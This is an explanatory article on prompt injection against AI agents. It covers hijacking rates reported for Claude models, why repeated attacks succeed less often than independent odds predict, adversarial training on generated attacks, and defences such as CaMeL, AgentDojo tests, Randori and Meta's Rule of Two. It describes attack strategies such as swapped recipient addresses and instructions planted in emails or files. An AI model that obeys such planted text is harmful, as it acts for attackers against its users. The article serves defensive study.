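Sonnet 4.5 was no harder to hijack than the older Sonnet 4, so a newer model isn't automatically safer in this respect. Opus 4.5 did better, but the improved safeguards had a larger effect than the choice of model, cutting Opus 4.5's hijacking rate by more than four-fifths.

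Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reports results by setting and number of attempts. In a coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts, according to VentureBeat. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded at least once in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A company that read only the coding result would greatly underestimate the risk to an agent that clicks through websites.

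Opus 4.6 also did well in an informal test with real attackers. Willison describes an email assistant whose system prompt had a short list of rules against following instructions in emails. People sent it 6,000 attacks, and nobody got it to reveal its secret. Willison credits the companies' training with making attacks much harder, but still advises against using such a system where an injection could do irreversible damage. His caution seems right, because the same model failed so often when it worked through a screen.

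The Decoder reports that no attack on a browser agent using the later Opus 5 succeeded in 129 test scenarios. This is an excellent result, but the sample is small. If the true success rate were 2% and the scenarios were independent, a test of this size would still show no successes about 7% of the time.

Anthropic also tested Opus 5 on a benchmark developed with Gray Swan and government institutes in Britain and the United States. According to TechFeed, the benchmark contains 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios involving coding, other tools and screen control. It replaced an earlier benchmark on which Claude models had little room left to improve. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. OpenAI reported 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, but it used a different selection of Gray Swan's attacks, so we can't tell from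 these results which company's model is safer.

### Why repeated attempts are not independent

Suppose each attempt has a 0.2% chance of success and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in 15 attempts is

1 − 0.998¹⁵ ≈ 3.0%.

Anthropic reports 2.0%. Rounding explains some of the difference, because any rate from 0.15% to 0.25% would appear as 0.2%. But even 0.15% would give 2.2%, and in other tests the gap is far too large for rounding to explain. The Opus 4.5 rows below use Gray Swan results from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

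| Test | One attempt | Attempts | Expected if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8, same benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, screen control, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |

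The likely reason is that some targets are much easier than others. Imagine 100 tasks, of which 97 are completely safe. On each of the other three, every attempt has a one in 15 chance of success. The average success rate for a single attempt is then 0.2%, as for Opus 5. After 15 attempts, the expected share of tasks on which the attacker has succeeded is

0.03 × [1 − (14/15)¹⁵] ≈ 1.9%.

This is close to the reported 2.0%, though many other mixtures would also fit. In this example, the attacker could keep trying forever and never succeed on more than 3% of the tasks. A failed attempt makes it more likely that the task is one of the safe ones, so the next attempt is less likely to work than the first.

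Similar attacks also tend to fail together. If a model has learned to ignore a trick, nine rewordings of it may add very little to the attacker's chances.

An adaptive attacker can raise the success rate, as in the tests by Chen and colleagues, because later attempts may improve on earlier ones. A persistent attacker could therefore achieve more in 15 attempts than a test with 15 attempts from a fixed collection of attacks would suggest. An average of one hijacking in 50 cases also understates the risk to a company whose own task is among the more vulnerable ones.

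### When more training attacks gave a weaker defence

He and colleagues reported in November 2026 that training on a larger collection of attacks can leave an agent easier to hijack than training on a smaller one. They ran two published attack generators, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small open model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

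The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection, rewarding it for finishing the user's task without doing what the attacker wanted. They tested both copies on the 40 AgentDojo tasks with three attack methods not used in training, and recorded the result of the most successful method. The copy trained on PISmith's larger collection was hijacked on 47.5% of the tasks, and the other copy on 27.5%.

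They repeated the comparison with Llama-3.1-8B and with a second training method, in which the model copies correct actions. The table also includes PIPETTE-Red, a generator they designed. Each entry is the number of tasks, out of 40, on which the attacker succeeded.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
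| Llama, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama, copying | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Qwen, copying | 6 | 5 | 1 |

PISmith collected more attacks than RL-Hammer on both models but gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. Two of those three differences are only one or two tasks, so the finding depends mostly on the first row. Even there, a rough calculation that treats all the results as independent suggests that a gap of eight or more tasks would appear by chance about one time in ten if the two collections were equally good. All the copies had some training against attacks, so the comparison doesn't show that training made a model worse than no training.

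The last column is stronger evidence, and it shows that size itself does no harm. PIPETTE-Red produced the largest collection, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen, and gave the best defence every time. He and colleagues think this is because its attacks were more varied. A generator that finds a working trick, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, can keep earning rewards by rewording it. The model then trains on thousands of versions of a few tricks and remains vulnerable to others.

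Both older generators had rules to encourage variety, but the rules measured differences in wording. PIPETTE-Red uses a language model to describe how each successful attack misleads the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. It reduces these descriptions to a set of recurring strategies and gives each new attack a bonus of

s × (1 − e),

where s is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails, and e is a score from 0 to 1 for how fully the known strategies explain it. An old trick in new words has an e close to 1 and earns almost nothing. A completely new idea that fails also earns nothing. The three collections differed in size and sampling as well as variety, so the experiment doesn't prove that variety was the cause, but the explanation fits the results well.

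Some of the attack success rates in the table are low partly because the model became worse at completing tasks in general, including the attacker's. Before training, the Llama model completed 40% of harmless AgentDojo tasks. After it had learned by copying from the two older collections, it completed only 15% to 16%.

He and colleagues therefore changed the training method too. Their full system teaches the agent to check, before it acts, whether the latest tool result contains an attempt to redirect it and whether each planned action serves the user's request. It also rewards individual words in the agent's reasoning, so that the agent learns which step went wrong and doesn't give up when a document looks suspicious. With this training, both small models completed slightly more harmless tasks than before. On GPT-OSS-20B, the stronger automated attacker's success rate fell from 92.5% to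 10%.

The second check resembles a permission rule, since a document can supply information for the user's task but can't authorise a new task. However, the model itself applies the rule, using the same reasoning that the hostile text is meant to influence.

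## CaMeL: limiting what external content can make an agent do

Filters and training both depend on a model handling hostile text correctly. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich published CaMeL, a design based on the assumption that a model may obey whatever it reads. One model plans the agent's actions before the agent opens any external content. Ordinary software then checks where the data in each action came from, and these checks don't depend on how an injection is worded.

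### Willison's two models

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant's work between two language models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never receives external content. The quarantined model reads emails and web pages but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, carries out the privileged model's instructions and stores the results.

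Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model has the controller fetch the email and store it under a label. It then has the quarantined model summarise the email stored under that label, and the controller show the user the result. The privileged model works only with labels, so an instruction in the email never reaches it.

Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake could let hostile text through to the privileged model. A hostile summary could also persuade the user to copy private data into a website.

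The CaMeL researchers found another weakness. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to send Bob a document when Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address, and an instruction in them could make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant would then follow the correct steps but send the document to the attacker.

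### How CaMeL handles a request

CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", keeps the two models and adds a record of where each value came from. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the caterer's address in the event notes and send the caterer the seating plan. The privileged model turns this request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. The model's only inputs are the request and descriptions of the available tools.

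| Line of the program | Value produced | Recorded source |
|---|---|---|
| Open the event notes | Notes | A file that outsiders can edit |
| Ask the quarantined model for the caterer's address in the notes | Address | The same file, through the quarantined model |
| Open the seating plan | Plan | The user's own file |
| Send the plan to the address | None | Rules check the plan and the address first |

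An interpreter, the software that runs the program, attaches tags to every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of tag, one for the value's sources and one for the people who may read it. A value made from other values inherits their sources, so the address is still tagged as coming from the notes after the quarantined model extracts it.

Before a tool runs, the interpreter applies the rules for that tool. Each rule is a piece of ordinary code that looks at the tool, the values it will use and their tags, and then allows or denies the action. A simplified rule for sending a file f to an address r might be

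allow if r ∈ readers(f) and sources(r) ⊆ T,

where T is the set of sources that the user trusts.

Suppose an outsider replaces the caterer's address in the notes with their own. The quarantined model returns the false address, and the program reaches its last line as planned. But the notes are not in T, so the rule blocks the email or the software asks the user to approve it. If the outsider had instead added an instruction to forward the payroll file, it would have had no effect, because no line of the program opens that file.

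The rule would also block the caterer's real address, since it came from the same notes. A developer can reduce this problem by allowing any address already in the user's contacts, but the user would still have to approve a new caterer's address.

The design also has a privacy benefit. The quarantined model's task is easier, so it can be a small model that runs on the user's own computer. The company that runs the larger model then never receives the user's documents.

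### What the AgentDojo tests found

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Meta tested Prompt Guard. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Edoardo Debenedetti worked on both AgentDojo and CaMeL, as did Florian Tramèr, who in 2023 had expected a security disaster from chatbots connected to the internet.

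The benchmark has 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, and a set of attacker's goals for each environment, such as sending money to the attacker. Pairing each task with every goal in its environment gives

40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629

security cases. A later version has 949 because it adds eight goals to the office environment. Ordinary code checks whether the agent completed the task and whether the attacker's goal was met. The researchers avoided using a language model as judge because an injection might fool the judge too.

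*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) compares CaMeL's published results for GPT-4o with those of an unprotected agent. *Kairos* (2026), a paper on a competing defence, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) report new runs of CaMeL.

| Test | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no defence | 83.0% | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o, CaMeL as published | 53.6% | 0.0% |
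| *Kairos*, no defence | 87.0% | 28.3% |
| *Kairos*, CaMeL with rules on | 40.4% | 0.4% |
| Garby, bank only, CaMeL with rules off | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| Garby, bank only, CaMeL with rules on | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |

CaMeL stopped almost every attack, but the agents completed far fewer tasks. According to the CaMeL paper, the design also made the agents read 2.82 times as many tokens and write 2.73 times as many.

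The loss largely disappears when every task includes an attack, because the unprotected GPT-4o agent then completed only 50.0% of its tasks, compared with 54.5% with CaMeL. But most users rarely encounter an attack, so the attack-free rates of 83.0% and 53.6% are closer to what they would experience.

The bank results show the separate effects of the fixed program and the rules. In 97 of the 144 bank cases, the attack needs an action that the user's task doesn't involve, so the program would normally have no line for it. In the other 47, the attacker could misuse a step already in the program, for example by changing who receives a payment. The rules guard against this, but they cut the completion rate almost in half because many legitimate bank tasks also involve acting on information from a file.

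CaMeL guarantees only that external content can't add an action to the program. The content can still change the values the program uses and which of its existing branches runs. Rewording an injection or trying it 200 times doesn't get around this limit, but repeated attempts often succeeded against models that relied on training alone.

### What CaMeL does not guarantee

An injection can still make the quarantined model write a false summary. CaMeL tags the summary as coming from the web page but cannot check whether it is true. The page that made Bing Chat deny that Einstein won a Nobel Prize could still mislead a user.

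Protecting the values depends on good rules, which somebody has to write and maintain. If a rule allows addresses from any file on the company's drive, it will allow one from a file that strangers can edit. Rules that are too strict will send users so many approval requests that they may start agreeing to all of them. The CaMeL paper acknowledges the burdens of maintaining rules and approving requests, and states that prompt injection attacks are "not fully solved".

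Some tasks can't be planned in advance because the next step depends on what the agent reads. One bank task asks the agent to follow the instructions in a file. With the rules off, the privileged model sometimes wrote a program that had a branch for every tool and used the file's contents to choose among them. This was consistent with CaMeL's design, but it gave the file's author almost as much power as the user, and two attacks succeeded.

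In a related case, a user asks an agent to pay whatever bill is in a file. If an attacker replaces the bill, the agent pays the wrong person while doing what the user asked. The CaMeL paper excludes this from the attacks it defends against. That is reasonable, because the user has let the file determine whom to pay, but people will want agents to do this kind of work.

CaMeL's interpreter can also lose track of where a value came from, as Garby and colleagues found in some situations. The rules check tags that record this origin, so a wrong tag can keep a rule from stopping an action. There is no mathematical proof that the tracking is complete.

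### Later versions and competing designs

Work in 2026 has tried to make CaMeL cover more kinds of agent and cost less. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested systems in which one agent gives jobs to others, with CaMeL's rules switched off. Protecting each agent separately wasn't enough, because text that one agent had treated as untrusted could reach another as part of its instructions. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time with each agent protected separately. No attack succeeded when the agents had to send instructions and data through separate channels.

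Individual CaMeL protection lowered the completion rate on a set of industrial maintenance tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better models apparently write programs that anticipate more of what could happen. Most of the remaining failures occurred because the agent needed a step that the program didn't include.

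This problem is worse for agents that operate a computer through its screen, since they normally look at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a program with branches for events such as a cookie notice appearing. The programs averaged 213 lines, compared with 52 for AgentDojo, and about half their steps were alternatives that didn't run. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. A misleading screen could still make it take the wrong branch, and it is hard to write rules for clicks because a click's effect depends on what is under the pointer.

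CaMeL normally detects a forbidden action only when the program reaches it, which may be after a lot of work. Nikolaou and colleagues' system checks the whole program before it starts. In their example, a security agent has to investigate an alert and then disconnect a computer, but company policy requires approval before the disconnection. The system can detect that the program has no approval step and prompt the model to add one. However, it may reject some safe programs because it considers paths that would never occur in practice.

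Garby and colleagues built Randori, an agent that enforces its rules but lets the program declare in advance that it will rely on certain external data. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the ordinary bank tasks, twice as many as CaMeL with its rules on. Across three models, attackers succeeded in two of 1,296 runs, both involving a file that told the agent whom to pay. Relying on external data lets Randori complete some useful tasks that CaMeL's rules block, but it carries the risk that those rules avoid.

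Other designs put their checks closer to the point where the agent acts. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) keeps sensitive data outside the agent and gives it reference numbers and short summaries instead. A separate program approves each exact request, so the agent can't change the recipient after approval. On AgentDojo, this agent completed 60.8% of ordinary tasks, compared with 70.1% without protection, and 0.64% of attacks succeeded. With the defence in *Kairos*, the agent completed 84.6% of ordinary tasks and 1.3% of attacks succeeded. Both defences preserved more of the agent's ability to complete tasks than CaMeL did in the reruns, though a few more attacks succeeded.

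### Why the fix for SQL injection doesn't carry over

In an article for the National Cyber Security Centre comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, David C gives a more general reason to limit what an agent can do.

Suppose a shop's website lets customers look up their orders by name. Badly written software joins its own command to whatever the customer types and sends the result to the database. If the customer types database code instead of a name, the database may run it, because nothing in the combined text marks which part the programmer wrote. An attacker could use this to copy or change the whole database.

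In a parameterised query, the software sends the command with a placeholder for the name. The database works out what the command does before it uses the name, and treats anything in the placeholder as data. If an attacker types the same code, the database only searches for a customer with that code as their name.

A language model has no such empty place, so David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority for them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary one, but David C argues that the risk in language models may never be eliminated. In June 2026, an OWASP researcher still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

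David C advises developers to limit the system's actions with safeguards that don't use a language model, and not to use a language model at all where they can't accept the remaining risk. The article also repeats a principle from an online discussion involving Willison: when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what the company would let the stranger do.

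CaMeL protects an agent's program roughly as a parameterised query protects a database command, by fixing the actions before the untrusted data arrives. The separation exists in the software around the models, and the quarantined model is still as easy to confuse as any other, so CaMeL is consistent with David C's argument.

SQL injection also shows how slowly a known fix can spread. According to David C, attacks peaked around 2010, and better defaults made them rare only after a decade of breaches. Companies are now adding language models to their products even though no equally complete fix exists for prompt injection.

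### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler limit that doesn't require a special interpreter. Under this rule, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrusted content, it can access private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside world. If it needs all three, a person should approve its actions, or the developer should provide another reliable check.

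| Meta's example | What the agent can do | What the developer restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | Search the web and use the customer's private details | A person confirms every booking or payment |
| Research assistant | Browse the web and fill in forms | No logged-in accounts and little private data |
| Internal coding agent | Change the company's working systems | It reads only material from trusted authors |

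EchoLeak needed all three properties, so removing any one of them would have prevented the leak. An agent can also change which of the properties it has during a session. For example, it can browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

The rule is easy to apply but much less precise than CaMeL. One email from a stranger gives the whole session the first property, even if the agent's next action is unrelated to that email. CaMeL tracks each value separately, so it could let the same agent reply to a colleague but block a message to an address the stranger supplied.

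Developers also have to decide what counts as sensitive. An agent that browses the web and makes small payments, like the one Zscaler tested, would satisfy the rule if its developer didn't count the payment tool as sensitive. Meta warns that an agent can satisfy the rule and still give users false information, and that a person may approve a harmful action without reading it.

### Is the protection worth the lost usefulness?

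*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025), a paper by some of the CaMeL researchers, proposes designs that deliberately sacrifice flexibility. They prevent agents from performing arbitrary tasks, because the researchers doubt that a general-purpose agent can be reliably safe with current language models.

The objection is that people want agents for those open-ended tasks, and AgentDojo may understate how much usefulness they would lose. *AgentDyn* (2026) compared five defences on AgentDojo and on a new set of more changeable tasks. With GPT-4o, most defences still completed more than half the AgentDojo tasks under attack, but all five completed far fewer of the new tasks than the unprotected agent did.

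A rough calculation shows when the loss is worth accepting. In the *Kairos* tests, CaMeL lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed by 46.6 percentage points and the attack success rate by 27.9 points. Let V be the value of a completed task, L the damage from a successful attack and q the share of tasks in which the agent meets an attack. If attacks are rare, CaMeL is worthwhile when

q × 0.279 × L > 0.466 × V.

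If one task in 1,000 involves an attack, L has to be about 1,670 times V. An agent that books restaurant tables probably wouldn't meet that condition, but one with access to a company's bank account easily could. The calculation somewhat understates CaMeL's benefit, because a person can often finish a task that the agent couldn't, and a determined attacker would succeed more often than the benchmark's fixed attacks do.

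Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a filter that uses a language model to remove suspicious instructions from each tool result. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, no attacks succeeded and the agent completed 74.1% of ordinary tasks, about 20 points more than with CaMeL. However, the filter has to recognise each attack, and the researchers concluded that the benchmark's attacks were too weak. Nasr and colleagues had already shown that adaptive attacks can defeat defences with near-perfect scores.

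Better-trained models also make CaMeL's benefit harder to see in such tests. In the benchmark for several agents, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, and Fable 5 resisted 98.5%. A company adding CaMeL to GPT-5.5 would have measured no improvement in security and some loss of usefulness. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the perfect score may reflect the benchmark's attacks rather than the model's security, since adaptive attackers in a large contest found weaknesses in every leading model.

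Developers can use different approaches for different actions. They could let a well-trained model summarise web pages freely but require approval from a fixed program or a person before it moves money. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, similarly distinguishes access from permission, since a valid login may let an agent into a system but doesn't establish which actions it may take there.
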